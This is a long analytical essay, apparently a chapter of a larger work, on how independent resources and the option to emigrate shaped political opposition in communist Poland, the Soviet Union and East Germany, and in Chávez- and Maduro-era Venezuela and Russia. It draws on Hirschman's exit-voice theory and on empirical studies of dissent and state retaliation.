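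Police had more to gain from raiding a Polish underground press than from seizing a Soviet typewriter. NOWa, the best-known Polish underground publisher, had only one high-output duplicator in August 1980, as Chojecki, one of its organizers, recalls in *NOW-a w karnawale*. Losing it would have cut output far more than losing any one typist in Moscow. The Poles could accept that risk because they had many small printers besides NOWa, and because sales and insurance could pay for a replacement.

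The Polish opposition used basements, private flats and Catholic Church buildings as premises. Pressure from believers and from Cardinal Wyszyński had won the Church some tolerated independence, which made possible a semi-independent university in Lublin, clubs of Catholic intellectuals and two Catholic periodicals (Doucette 2017, *Books Are Weapons*). In October 1979 KOR members held a hunger strike in Warsaw's Holy Cross Church. Under martial law, thousands came to the masses that priests held for the country, and parishes handed out food and clothing. The Church could not guarantee its own people's safety, and in 1984 police officers murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, the best known of the priests who held these masses.

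The Church could also hold money for the opposition. In early December 1981 Solidarity's leaders in Wrocław expected the government to freeze the union's accounts, so they withdrew 80 million zlotys in cash and took it to the archbishop's residence. Ten days later the government declared martial law. It seized the money the union had left in state banks, but the Wrocław branch still had the cash to fund its underground work.

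Poland's private farms were a more substantial form of private property than the typewriters Soviet citizens owned. Farmers resisted collectivization, and collective farms never held more than about a tenth of the arable land. Officials could not dismiss a man who worked his own fields, although the state sold him his coal and fertilizer and bought much of his crop. The independent press had publications for farmers as early as 1977. But KOR began among city intellectuals and Solidarity in a state shipyard, so private farms explain less of the Polish opposition than Friedman's argument, or the example of Holmes County, would suggest.

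### How much American money mattered

Money from Western governments and unions came mostly after martial law. The figures overlap, and those for secret payments are hard to check.

| Source | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency | $20 million | from the early 1980s |
| National Endowment for Democracy, paid for by Congress | $9 million | 1984–1989 |
| American unions' Polish Workers' Aid Fund | over $500,000 | 1980s |

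The CIA figure comes from Seth Jones's book *A Covert Action*, as cited in The Federalist's *How Reagan Helped Poland Overthrow the Evil Empire* (2019), an admiring review in a conservative magazine. The Endowment's figure comes from Polish History, and the unions' from Democracy Digest's *Domino Effect*. The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, also distributed some of the Endowment's money through its own institute, so adding all its aid to the Endowment's would count some dollars twice. LAWCHA's *Solidarity to Shock Therapy* (2022) traces hundreds of thousands of dollars from the unions through an office in Brussels, and describes the CIA's separate and deliberately complicated channels. The Institute for Democracy in Eastern Europe's *Committee in Support of Solidarity* describes an American group that supported the publishers' consortium, which passed help on to dozens of underground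 publishing houses.

Historians disagree about what this money achieved. Jones argues that Reagan's aid was much greater than anyone had thought. According to the Wilson Center's *Empowering Revolution*, Gregory Domber denies that the United States was directly responsible for the collapse of communism and credits Polish dissidents whom American policy strengthened. The Polish historian Paweł Zyzak, in *Domino Effect*, criticizes Domber for mainly giving an official version and says the CIA's support is hard to trace. He thinks the AFL-CIO was the decisive influence. Chenoweth (2013), in *AFL-CIO Support for Solidarity*, also calls the unions' effort unparalleled, though he co-directs an institute for democracy in the region and is hardly neutral.

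By August 1980, before any of the three sums in the table, Poland had about 80 independent periodicals with an estimated 200,000 readers. A year later Solidarity had ten million members. Émigrés' gifts and smuggled duplicators had helped the opposition grow, but the American money came too late to explain its size. That money could explain how the opposition survived after 1981.

The sums were modest in dollar terms. Polish History contrasts the CIA's programme with the $5 billion that went to the Afghan resistance. But an average monthly wage in Poland was worth perhaps $25 on the black market. The CIA's and the Endowment's money together came to about $4 million a year, which, had it all reached Poland as cash, could have paid more than ten thousand people the average wage. Dollars could also buy foreign equipment. Underground publishers earned zlotys from their readers, which no Scandinavian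 firm would accept for an offset press.

Foreign money made dissenters independent of their own government, but it also made it easier for that government to call them foreign agents. The CIA hid its payments because exposure would have harmed the people it was helping, and the Soviet authorities built their last case against Solzhenitsyn's fund on the accusation that it took money from foreign organizations.

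### Why Poland's opposition grew and the Soviet one did not

Bertram, using figures by the historian Jan Olaszek, counts more than 6,500 books and at least 5,500 periodicals published in Poland outside the censorship before 1989. The Soviet figure is a little over 300 periodicals. Because the Soviet Union had more than seven times as many people, Poland produced over a hundred times as many periodicals per person. The counts are rough, since a typed bulletin read by forty people in Siberia is easy to miss, but no plausible error would close a gap this large.

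Resources account for some of the difference between the Polish and Soviet oppositions. Polish opponents had duplicators, paying readers, churches and a large diaspora, while Soviet opponents had typewriters, donations and one famous novelist's royalties. Within the Soviet Union, too, people with a church behind them could do what the Moscow intellectuals could not, or did not try to do. In Lithuania, where the Catholic Church was strong, the typed *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania* ran from 1971 to 1989, outlasting the Moscow bulletin by six years. Baptists who refused to register with the state ran secret presses in several parts of the Soviet Union. The KGB found one on a remote Latvian farm in 1974, with tons of paper.

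The Baptists' presses are also evidence that resources alone do not explain the difference. The Baptists had no legal source of paper or machines either, and no tolerated church hierarchy like Poland's, but they had committed members who trusted one another and gave regularly. Kuroń's worry in 1976 suggests that KOR might easily have stayed with typewriters too, so the opposition in Warsaw differed from Moscow's partly because it decided to print.

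Bertram thinks repression was generally milder in Poland, where the leadership held back in the 1970s for fear of losing Western loans, and where the security service preferred to plant agents in publishing houses rather than shut them all down. Soviet leaders could sell oil, so they were less vulnerable to pressure from lenders.

Soviet workers had grievances like those of the Poles. In June 1962 soldiers ended a strike over higher food prices in Novocherkassk, in southern Russia, by shooting more than twenty people dead. The government buried the dead in secret, and most of the country heard nothing for years. Polish soldiers also shot strikers, in December 1970. But by 1976 some Poles were willing to travel to the towns where police had beaten workers, write down what had happened, print it and raise money for the victims. Independent resources did not create the unrest, since Poland had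 uprisings in 1956 and 1970 with almost no underground press, but they kept its organizers fed and in touch between strikes.

In *Uncivil Society*, which Doucette disputes, Stephen Kotkin argues that the Polish government, like its neighbours, fell because of foreign debt and the withdrawal of Soviet support, and that the opposition mattered much less. He may be right about why the government fell, but his argument does not explain the size of the Polish opposition, since Hungary also had heavy debts and produced only a few dozen underground publications.

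Evers wrote in 1989 that as long as a command economy lasted, the authorities would regain power after every revolt, because they were the only employers. In Poland, they used tanks to regain power in 1981, and regained it only partly. In June 1989, when the state still owned nearly all large industry, Solidarity's candidates won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate and every seat they could contest in the lower house. The agreement that led to the election also allowed Solidarity a legal daily newspaper, *Gazeta Wyborcza*. After thirteen years of smuggling and pilfering paper, the opposition now depended on the government to allocate it.

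## East Germany and the choice between leaving and protesting

Most Polish and Soviet critics had to oppose their governments from inside the country or give up. East Germans had a richer neighbor, West Germany, which treated them as its own citizens and helped them find homes and jobs. A critic who moved there gained independent resources immediately, but could no longer oppose the government from inside East Germany. The usual terms for leaving and protesting, "exit" and "voice", come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He returned to this choice after the East German state collapsed.

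### Exit, voice and loyalty

Exit means leaving a provider, employer or state for another, and voice means complaining or protesting to change it from within. The blog post *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* gives the example of someone who buys soggy cornflakes and can either switch brands or write to the maker. In Hirschman's book, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave a declining organization and more willing to complain about it. In his later article *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman criticized economists for praising competition, which works through exit, and disregarding what voice could contribute.

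Hirschman argued that discontented people who cannot leave have only voice, meaning complaint or protest, so a complete monopoly should receive more complaints than a firm with rivals. He also argued that a monopolist may gain from a little competition, because the customers who care most about quality complain the loudest and leave first. His example was the Nigerian railways, which lost their most demanding customers to lorries and then had less reason to improve, since the state covered their losses. He thought rulers could benefit in the same way. Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he joked that the region's generous right of asylum was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

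A ruler would do best to choose who leaves, keeping workers and letting agitators go. East Germany's government did not have this control during its first twelve years.

### Departures before the Wall

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between its founding in October 1949 and August 1961, out of a population of some 18 million. For most of that time they could leave by taking a city train from East to West Berlin. Many were young, and doctors and engineers left in large numbers, so people who might have led an opposition were living in West Germany.

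The events of 1953 do not fit Hirschman's idea that exit (leaving) weakens voice (protest). More than 330,000 people left East Germany that year, the highest figure of the period, yet the same year saw the only mass uprising before 1989. In June, Berlin building workers struck over higher work quotas. The government withdrew the increase, but strikes and demonstrations spread to hundreds of towns the next day, until Soviet tanks ended them.

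The government closed the Berlin border on 13 August 1961. Protest was now the only outlet for discontent, yet the country stayed mostly quiet for 28 years. Closing the border had made protest no safer, and people remembered the tanks of 1953. People who cannot leave may still decide that protest is too dangerous.

### Expelling critics and selling prisoners

After 1961 the government could choose who left, and it used this power against its critics. The singer Wolf Biermann, whom it had barred from performing and publishing since 1965, earned royalties from records and books that came out in the West. In November 1976 the government let him give a concert in Cologne and then took away his citizenship so that he could not come back. More than a hundred writers and artists signed a protest, and many of them moved west in the following years without being expelled, which left fewer critics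 in the country.

East Germany's government also profited from letting people leave. Between 1963 and 1989 West Germany bought the release of about 33,000 political prisoners, many of whom East German courts had jailed for trying to leave. The usual price from the late 1970s was nearly 96,000 West German marks per prisoner, which West Germany mostly paid in goods such as oil, copper and coffee. Hirschman's monopolist benefits when its angriest customers leave because it no longer has to listen to them, but East Germany's government also received scarce foreign goods for releasing its prisoners.

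Each time the government let someone go, it showed the people who remained that leaving was possible. In 1984 it let more than 30,000 applicants go within a few months, apparently hoping to clear the backlog, but by the summer of 1989 more than 100,000 applications were waiting. Officials often punished applicants by having them demoted or dismissed, which also left them with less to lose. In Jena in 1983 some applicants stood silently in a circle on a town square to press their case. Mueller argues that such acts are protests in their own right and, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule.

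### What the churches supplied

Critics who stayed depended mainly on the Protestant churches, the largest organizations in the country that the ruling party did not run. Church hospitals, cemeteries and parish offices could hire people whom state employers had dismissed. West German churches sent money and materials, which made parishes less dependent on the state. The parishes had meeting rooms and duplicating machines. The rules on printing left the churches some freedom for internal papers, so an environmental library in the rooms of Berlin's Zion Church marked its newsletter "for internal church use only". When the secret police raided the library in November 1987 and arrested several people, supporters held vigils, Western reporters covered them, and the police released the prisoners within days.

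West German radio and television provided a way to reach the East German public. They broadcast in German, and most of the country could receive them, except the area around Dresden, which was jokingly called the valley of the clueless. But the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, who compared the two areas, concluded that Western television had made East Germans more content with their government. Many people watched it for entertainment, which may have made them less eager to live in the West.

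The churches' help had limits. In 1988 church officials in Leipzig took control of the Monday prayers at the Nikolaikirche, a church in the city centre, away from the activist groups for some months. Informers also worked inside the groups, among them Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents and reported on them. In June 1989 the secret police counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 members, nearly all of them linked to churches. This opposition was tiny compared with Solidarity in Poland. Resources alone probably don't explain the difference, since the East Germans had church buildings, Western money and better access to foreign broadcasters than the Poles. The steady departure of people who would have led an opposition is a likelier reason.

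### Leipzig and Dresden in 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began taking down the fence on its border with Austria, and from 11 September it let East Germans cross. Others climbed into the West German embassy in Prague. About 340,000 people, roughly 2% of the population, left East Germany that year.

The Leipzig protests grew out of the Monday prayers, where people waiting for permission to leave had been gathering and chanting "We want out". According to Hirschman's later essay, as quoted in *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, a single voice answered "I'm staying here" on 4 September, and a week later people were chanting "We're staying here" together. The leavers and stayers were at first separate and somewhat hostile groups, but they eventually joined under the slogan "We are the people".

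Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 gave him several explanations of the slogan "We're staying here." Some meant that they would stay even though they disliked the place. Others meant that the government would not get rid of them so easily, a reasonable response to a state that had been sending its critics out of the country since the 1960s.

In Dresden, people hoping to leave had filled the city, and the police cleared the train station by force. Rioting followed, with some in the crowd chanting that they wanted to leave and others that they were staying. On 8 October protesters sat down in a nearby square, and a young priest persuaded a police official to let them choose representatives. By Hirschman's account, within five days the crowd had gone from rushing to leave to organized negotiation.

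Protesters marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989, by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's count. More than 300,000 people marched on 6 November, three days before the Wall opened. The opposition got cameras from Roland Jahn, a protester from Jena whom the government had expelled in 1983 by having police lock him into a westbound train. He had become a television journalist in West Berlin and smuggled the cameras to friends in the East. Two of them filmed the march of 9 October from a church tower, and West German television showed the footage the next evening.

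Hirschman had to revise his theory after the events of 1989. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he wrote that people had mostly experienced leaving and protesting as alternatives, but that in 1989 the two combined to bring down the regime. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the events at close range, with pointing out that they contradicted his model.

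### Pfaff and Kim's comparison of districts

Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the connection between leaving and protesting in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2003. They compared East German districts by how many residents had left and how much protest followed in 1989. They argued that departures encourage protest by showing the people who remain how widespread discontent is, but also hinder it by removing the friends and organizers through whom it spreads. They therefore expected protest to rise with departures up to a point and then fall. They found this pattern, with the most protest in districts that had lost a moderate share of their people.

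Suppose, as an invented example, that a town has 100 potential organizers, and that the chance of each remaining one being willing to act is twice the share who have left, up to 100%. If nobody leaves, nobody acts. If 10 leave, an average of 18 of the remaining 90 act. If 50 leave, all 50 who remain act, but if 80 leave, only 20 remain to act.

The rising half of Pfaff and Kim's curve, where protest increases with emigration, is the weaker evidence, because a badly run district would produce both emigrants and protesters even if neither influenced the other. The falling half is harder to explain by discontent alone, since more discontent should have produced more protest. In his later book, *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff argues that mass departure gave protesters a focal point that everyone could see and react to at the same moment.

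### A game between a citizen and a government

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) formalized Hirschman's scheme in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* to study when a government gives in to protest. In their model, the government has already taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen, such as part of her pay. She can leave, protest, or quietly accept the loss, which is all they mean by loyalty. If she protests, the government either restores the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

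Leaving is worth *E* to a citizen, and protesting lowers her payoff by *c*, which includes the risk of prison or dismissal. The government gains *L* if she stays loyal, through her work, taxes or political support.

| What happens | Citizen receives | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays quiet | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
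| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Clark and colleagues found that a government gives way only if the citizen prefers leaving to accepting the loss (*E* > 0) and the government values her loyalty more than what it took (*L* > 1). She will protest only if winning is worth at least as much to her as leaving (*E* ≤ 1 − *c*).

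Suppose that leaving is worth 0.5 to an East Berlin nurse in 1960, before the Wall, that protesting lowers her payoff by 0.3, and that her loyalty is worth 2 to the government. If the government ignores her protest, she will leave, because leaving then gives her 0.2 and staying gives her −0.3. The government gets 1 if she leaves and 2 if it gives way, so it gives way. She expects this and protests, which leaves her with 0.7.

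If the same nurse is behind the Wall in 1962, when trying to leave might get her shot, we can set the value of leaving at −0.5. She will stay even if the government ignores her, so it ignores her and keeps both her pay cut and her loyalty, a total of 3. She would lose 0.3 by protesting, so she keeps quiet. She has lost all her influence over the government, although it values her as much as before.

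The nurse's choice also depends on how much she would lose by protesting. If that loss had been 0.6 in 1960, even a successful protest would have left her with 0.4, less than the 0.5 she could get by taking the train, so she would have left without protesting. The same may be true of most of the 2.7 million people who left.

In this model, Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit, such as emigrating, moving savings, working less or voting for someone else. A second employer, a customer base the opponent doesn't control or a plot of land therefore raises *E*, and the independent resources in earlier cases can be read as exits. Dalton Trumbo had an exit from the major studios because the King brothers would buy his scripts.

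Clark and colleagues also let the government decide at the start whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on the citizen takes it only if she cannot leave. The people with the most power therefore never need to protest, and quiet citizens may be powerful, powerless or satisfied. A sole employer who has never dismissed a critic is hard to judge for the same reason.

### When the state gains nothing from the citizen

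If the loyalty of the 1960 nurse, who can leave, is worth 0.5 to the government instead of 2, the government gets 0.5 by giving way to her protest and 1 by ignoring it. It therefore ignores her, and she leaves. When *L*, the value of loyalty, is 1 or less, a government in this model never gives way to protest, however good the citizen's alternatives are. Clark and colleagues call such a government autonomous, and in the longer version of the game it always takes the benefit.

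The model assumes that *L*, the value of the nurse's loyalty to the government, is above zero, but the case where it is zero follows directly. The government then gets 1 by ignoring her, whether or not she leaves, and 0 by giving way. When her loyalty was worth 2, her ability to leave cut the government's payoff from ignoring her from 3 to 1, but now leaving takes nothing from the government. Independent resources may still improve her life by letting her leave, but they give her no leverage over the government.

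Clark and colleagues use this to explain why governments that rely on revenue from oil or copper tend to remain authoritarian. In their account, the effect depends on the share, not the amount, of a government's revenue that comes from natural resources rather than from citizens who could move their money. The same reasoning would apply to a state whose machines did the citizens' work.

This result comes from a simple two-player model and concerns whether protest succeeds, whereas Friedman's claim was about whether opposition can exist at all. A dissenter with a private income may go on publishing for decades while the government ignores her, but the model excludes her because in it a citizen who knows she will be ignored never protests. Clark and colleagues allow for protests that fail, but only where the citizen has misjudged the government. They add that a government unsure who can leave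 may give in even to people who cannot.

### What the model leaves out

The game has only one citizen, who both threatens to leave and protests. In Leipzig, the people leaving and the people protesting were largely different. Those who stayed gained from the departures without threatening to leave themselves, and many of them were protesting against the departures.

Clark and colleagues also assume that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together or never had it. A government may depend heavily on ten thousand nurses but not on any one of them. Before they can use that dependence, the nurses have to find one another, and each would rather the others took the risk.

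*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply in a political science journal, argues that restrictions on exit can solve this problem, because people who cannot leave have more reason to organize. On this view, citizens have influence when leaving is easy or very hard, and are weakest in between. Solidarity seems to support the argument, since most of its members had no realistic way out of Poland. Clark and colleagues could answer that a strike withdraws loyalty and so counts as exit, but under a definition that broad, it is hard to find an effective protest that would count against their argument.

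The timing of the East German marches also supports the reply. Clark and colleagues explain the protests by the opening in Hungary, which gave citizens a credible way to leave. But on 3 October the government suspended free travel to Czechoslovakia, the route to both Prague and Hungary, and did not restore it until 1 November. In those four weeks, when almost no one could leave, the Leipzig marches grew from perhaps 20,000 people to about 300,000. The earlier departures had probably shown people how many others were discontented, and the border closure then kept them in the country, where they could protest.

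The government's choices also depended on Moscow. Soviet troops had rescued the East German government in 1953, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that they would not do so again. This made ignoring a crowd riskier, and the model does not account for that change.

The model also assumes that no one acts from conscience. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed Leipzig residents about the marches and found that discontent led people to march mainly when they also felt a duty to take part and believed that their own presence would help. A single marcher among 70,000 had almost no effect on the outcome, so if people had weighed only the costs and gains in the model, most of the marchers would have stayed at home.

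## What opposition costs when the state pays: Venezuela and Russia

Nobody could measure what ordinary people in the Soviet bloc lost by opposing their governments, because those governments, unlike Venezuela's, did not publish lists of their opponents. In 2003 the Venezuelan state employed only about one worker in six, and President Hugo Chávez's opponents had the support of private employers and most of the country's private television channels. Within twenty years the state was also supplying most households with some of their food.

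### Three petitions and a database

Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets voters recall an elected official halfway through the term if a fifth of the electorate signs a petition. Chávez's opponents collected signatures against him three times in 2002 and 2003. The Supreme Court stopped the first attempt, and the Electoral Council rejected the second because it came before the midpoint of his term. The council then ran the third signing itself, at 2,700 stations over four days. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) reports that more than 4.7 million people signed at least one of the three petitions.

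Signers had to give their names, identity card numbers and fingerprints. Two months after the first petition, Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, put the list on his website, supposedly so that people could check whether someone had forged their signatures. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." The council then said it could not verify 1.2 million signatures on the third petition and made those signers return in May 2004 to sign again. More than half did, although the earlier lists had been online for over a year. Their signatures forced a recall vote that August, and Chávez won it with 59%.

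By then Chávez's supporters had turned the third list into a computer program known as Maisanta, which spread through the public sector after the vote. An official who typed in an identity number could see the person's name, address and date of birth, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in several of the government's social programmes. The Citizens' Council in Yazoo City had published 53 names in a newspaper, but Maisanta covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An AI allocator's records could likewise combine political and benefit information for every citizen.

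### What a signature cost

Hsieh and colleagues matched the Maisanta database to Venezuela's national household survey by sex, date of birth and parish. This gave them 145,937 people whose jobs and earnings they could compare between 1997 and 2006. Because signers had earned about 9.5% more than non-signers before the petitions and had spent longer at school, the economists measured how the gap between the groups changed, rather than comparing them only after 2004.

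The gap between signers and non-signers stayed roughly constant until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the published version, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) put the fall in employment at 1.3 points.

The best evidence that the Maisanta database caused the losses comes from comparing signers with one another. The names from all three petitions had been online, but the database contained only the third list. People who had signed only the earlier petitions lost no earnings, while those who had signed the third lost 8 or 9%.

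One weakness of the study is that people chose whether to sign. Those who expected Chávez's policies to ruin their trade had an extra reason to sign, so the policies, rather than signing, could explain their lost earnings. Hsieh and colleagues tested this by looking at non-signers with schooling, occupations and industries similar to those of signers, and found no significant fall in their earnings.

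The economists also could not follow the same people over time, because 90% of respondents dropped out before completing all six rounds of the survey. If the most successful signers emigrated after the recall failed, the average for the rest would fall without anyone having been punished. The survey's public files also omit dates of birth from late 2004, so the economists could match people in 2005 and 2006 only if an earlier round had covered them. Their matching method therefore changed just before the drop appeared. This change would distort the result only if signers and non-signers dropped out of the survey for different reasons, and it does not easily explain why only signers of the third petition lost out.

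The table uses Hsieh and colleagues' estimates to show where signers worked. Each figure is the change since 1997–2002 relative to non-signers, in percentage points. The private row is the remainder after the other two.

| Type of job | 2003–04 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| State | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Private, formal | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Informal, such as street trading | +2.1 | +2.8 |

Most of the fall in state jobs came after officials had the Maisanta software, and it amounted to about a tenth of public employment. Most of the move into informal work had happened earlier, so Maisanta cannot have caused it. A more likely cause is the two-month national strike against Chávez that began in December 2002, which hurt many private firms. Signers' share of formal private jobs did not fall further after 2004, so there is little sign that private employers used the list as American broadcasters and their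 sponsors had used *Red Channels*.

An average loss of 5% could mean that every signer lost a twentieth of their income or that one in ten lost half. The second is probably closer to what happened. Hsieh and colleagues commissioned a poll of 1,248 people in 2008. Some 13% had changed jobs since 2002, and about a tenth of those, or roughly 16 people, said politics was part of the reason. Even if others were afraid to admit it, most signers seem to have lost little or nothing. By Friedman's standard, the loss was tolerable for most signers, though it may not have been for a teacher or nurse whose only likely employer was the state.

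Friedman thought the Hollywood blacklist failed because it cost employers money. Hsieh and colleagues roughly estimated that moving signers into worse jobs cost Venezuela about 3% of its output, assuming that employers lost as much as the workers did. But the officials who checked the database did not have to pay for the damage, and no rival ministry could profit by hiring the people they rejected.

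### Food boxes and the Fatherland Card

Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez in 2013, and oil revenue collapsed soon afterwards. In 2016 his government replaced general price subsidies with boxes of cheap food, which local committees delivered to homes. Rodríguez (2024) reports in *How Clientelism Works* that the scheme grew to reach about 90% of households.

Pro-government organizations chose most of each committee's members. A volunteer delivered the food boxes to no more than fifteen families on their own street and collected the money. The volunteer could not see how anyone had voted but would know who had gone to an opposition rally. When there were too few boxes, one committee member said, "if we have to prioritize, we prioritize", and refused to feed a critic of the government ahead of a revolutionary.

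In January 2017 the Venezuelan government began issuing the Fatherland Card, an electronic identity card. Human Rights Watch's *Hostages of Hunger in Venezuela* (2018) reported that more than 16 million people, about half the population, had one within a year. They needed it for food boxes, some medical procedures, housing, school supplies, pensions and bonuses. Penfold's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (2018) adds that the card gave officials live data on a person's public employment and cash transfers.

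A Human Rights Watch writer was at a protest in Caracas when some of the protesters recognized the woman who distributed food boxes in their neighbourhood. She was talking to a member of an armed pro-government gang. When she noticed them looking, she shouted that people who had joined the protests would get no more boxes. Most of them had received none by the time Human Rights Watch published the account. One neighbour could punish protesters in a way that had taken several lenders and employers in Yazoo City.

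Officials also used the card at elections. In July 2017 Maduro asked people to have their cards scanned after voting, and said that "we will know who fulfilled their obligations to the Fatherland." For the regional elections that October, the governing party set up card-renewal booths, called Red Points, beside polling stations. Penfold cites voters who had to leave their cards at a booth until they had voted. By the end of the afternoon, staff could see who had not renewed and contact them. Caracas Chronicles' *No Food for You… If You Don't Vote for Us* (2018) quotes a news report that the card let officials track who had voted. None of these sources shows that it recorded how people voted, but many voters could not have been sure that it didn't.

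The government won 18 of the 23 states in October 2017, although opinion polls had favoured the opposition. Penfold argues that the card and the food boxes were the main reason, though he concedes that reports of people having to vote to renew their cards are anecdotal. The effect looks smaller in his own figures. Among people registered for food boxes, 63% voted, compared with about 61% nationally, and 60% of those voters chose the government, compared with 54% nationally. Even that difference may not result from pressure. Rodríguez points out that government supporters are more willing to sign up for a government scheme, so they will be overrepresented among its recipients even if officials offer it to everybody.

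### Who got extra boxes in Barinas

Rodríguez found a way around this problem in Barinas, Chávez's home state. An opposition candidate was ahead in the November 2021 election for governor when the Supreme Court annulled the vote, forcing a rerun on 9 January 2022. Hardly anyone had expected the rerun, so officials could not have planned food distribution around it. Rodríguez used a March 2022 survey of 2,500 heads of household to compare households in Barinas with those in neighbouring Apure, a similar state that had no second election.

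He estimated that the repeat election nearly quadrupled a household's odds of receiving at least one box. That result depends partly on his statistical model, because in the raw figures the share of families receiving boxes rose more in Apure than in Barinas before the vote and fell faster in Barinas after it. The evidence on who benefited is firmer. Among people who had voted in November for a third party, usually a moderate opposition coalition, the number of boxes rose by 26% more than among people who had voted for the governing party. Voters for the main opposition did about as well as voters for the governing party.

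Barinas voters were also much more likely than Apure voters to say that their December box had come early. The government's candidate, Chávez's former son-in-law Jorge Arreaza, still lost by 14 points. Some people who received more boxes switched to the government, but the link disappears once Rodríguez allows for differences between municipalities.

If officials had used food mainly to punish people for voting against the government, the main opposition's voters should have done worse than the government's. Officials apparently gave the extra food to people whose votes they might win. But Rodríguez measured voting, which is secret, by what people told an interviewer. A sample of 2,500 households would also contain very few protest organizers, so his findings are compatible with the incident in Caracas. A government may bribe undecided voters while cutting off the people who oppose it in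 public.

The boxes had also become less important. Rodríguez calculated from a 2020 survey that they supplied about 7% of the food an average household consumed. Losing a box would have been far more serious in 2017 and 2018, when most Venezuelans were eating less because of shortages.

### The July 2024 election and the card since

Before the July 2024 presidential election, the authorities barred María Corina Machado, who had won the opposition's primary, from running. Edmundo González, a retired diplomat, stood in her place. The government also made it risky to do business with Machado. Officials closed restaurants and hotels that had served her, including a roadside restaurant that had sold her empanadas, and police detained people who had supplied trucks and sound equipment for her rallies. The Citizens' Councils had put similar pressure on shopkeepers' suppliers in Orangeburg, though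 they had no tax office to do it for them.

The Electoral Council declared that Maduro had won by 52% to 43% but never published the results for each polling station. The opposition published results from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, using printed tally sheets its volunteers had collected. These gave González about two-thirds of the vote and Maduro about 30%. The evidence came from the state's own equipment, since each machine had to print copies for the parties' witnesses.

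If the tally sheets are genuine, as independent experts who examined them concluded, millions of people must have accepted the government's food and then voted against it. Many families depended less on the state than in 2018 because the government had stopped enforcing most price controls and let people trade in dollars, and because many of the nearly eight million Venezuelans who had emigrated sent money home.

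Dissent here means open opposition, and people who opposed Maduro openly fared much worse than those who only voted against him in secret. Police arrested about two thousand people in the weeks after the election, González went into exile in Spain, and Machado went into hiding. Union leaders reported that state bodies, including the oil company, had forced out employees who sympathized with the opposition. Maduro began another term in January 2025.

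The card's online platform, Patria, became more important to people who lived on state pay. The minimum wage, which is also the floor for pensions, had been stuck at 130 bolívares a month since March 2022, when it was worth about $30. By the end of 2025 it was worth less than a dollar. Instead of raising the wage, the government paid public employees a monthly bonus through Patria, about $120 by 2025. Maduro's government exploited the gap in Hamilton's clause on judges' pay by letting inflation wipe out the wage that the law guaranteed and replacing part of it with a payment that officials could withhold.

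American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and took him to the United States. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and her government kept paying bonuses through Patria in the months that followed. The payments still depended on a register that Maduro's officials had built.

### Russia's missing protesters

Russia also has private employers, and many opposition supporters worked for them. In December 2011 tens of thousands of people gathered in Moscow to protest against fraud in the parliamentary election. Small donations, many of them sent online, paid for the stage and sound equipment. The organizers still depended on the city government, which had to approve each rally in a square or on an avenue.

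In *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017), the political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld studied who protested in Russia. An ordinary opinion poll would include too few protesters to be much use. If 100,000 of Russia's roughly 115 million adults had protested, even a survey of 34,000 people would include only about 30 protesters. Rosenfeld therefore borrowed the case-control method, which epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They compare patients with people from the general population to see which characteristics are more common among the patients.

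Rosenfeld's cases were protesters interviewed by the Levada Center, an independent polling organization, at four Moscow demonstrations between December 2011 and January 2013. At some rallies, people had to enter through police metal detectors, where interviewers stopped them at a fixed interval. On marches, interviewers chose people by counting along the rows. The comparison group came from a November 2009 survey of 33,997 people across Russia. A few of these respondents may have later protested, which would slightly blur the comparison, but her statistical model allows for this.

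In an appendix, Rosenfeld calculates an index for each group by dividing its share of the protesters by its share of Moscow's population. An index of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| | State sector | Outside the state sector |
|---|---|---|
| Middle class | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| Everyone else | 0.19 | 0.76 |

Each index is also the group's rate of protest divided by the city's average rate, so the ratio of two indices is the ratio of the groups' rates. Middle-class people in the state sector were therefore about 55% as likely to protest as middle-class people outside it (1.18 ÷ 2.13). Among everyone else, people in the state sector were 25% as likely to protest as those outside it. Working for the state may have made more difference to poorer employees because they had smaller savings and perhaps fewer other employers to turn to. Middle-class state employees still protested more than the average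 Muscovite, and more than working-class people outside the state sector.

Rosenfeld found that state-sector professionals were less likely to protest than those in private firms, even after she accounted for their ideology. She estimated that another 90,000 people would have protested if state-sector professionals had turned out at the private-sector rate.

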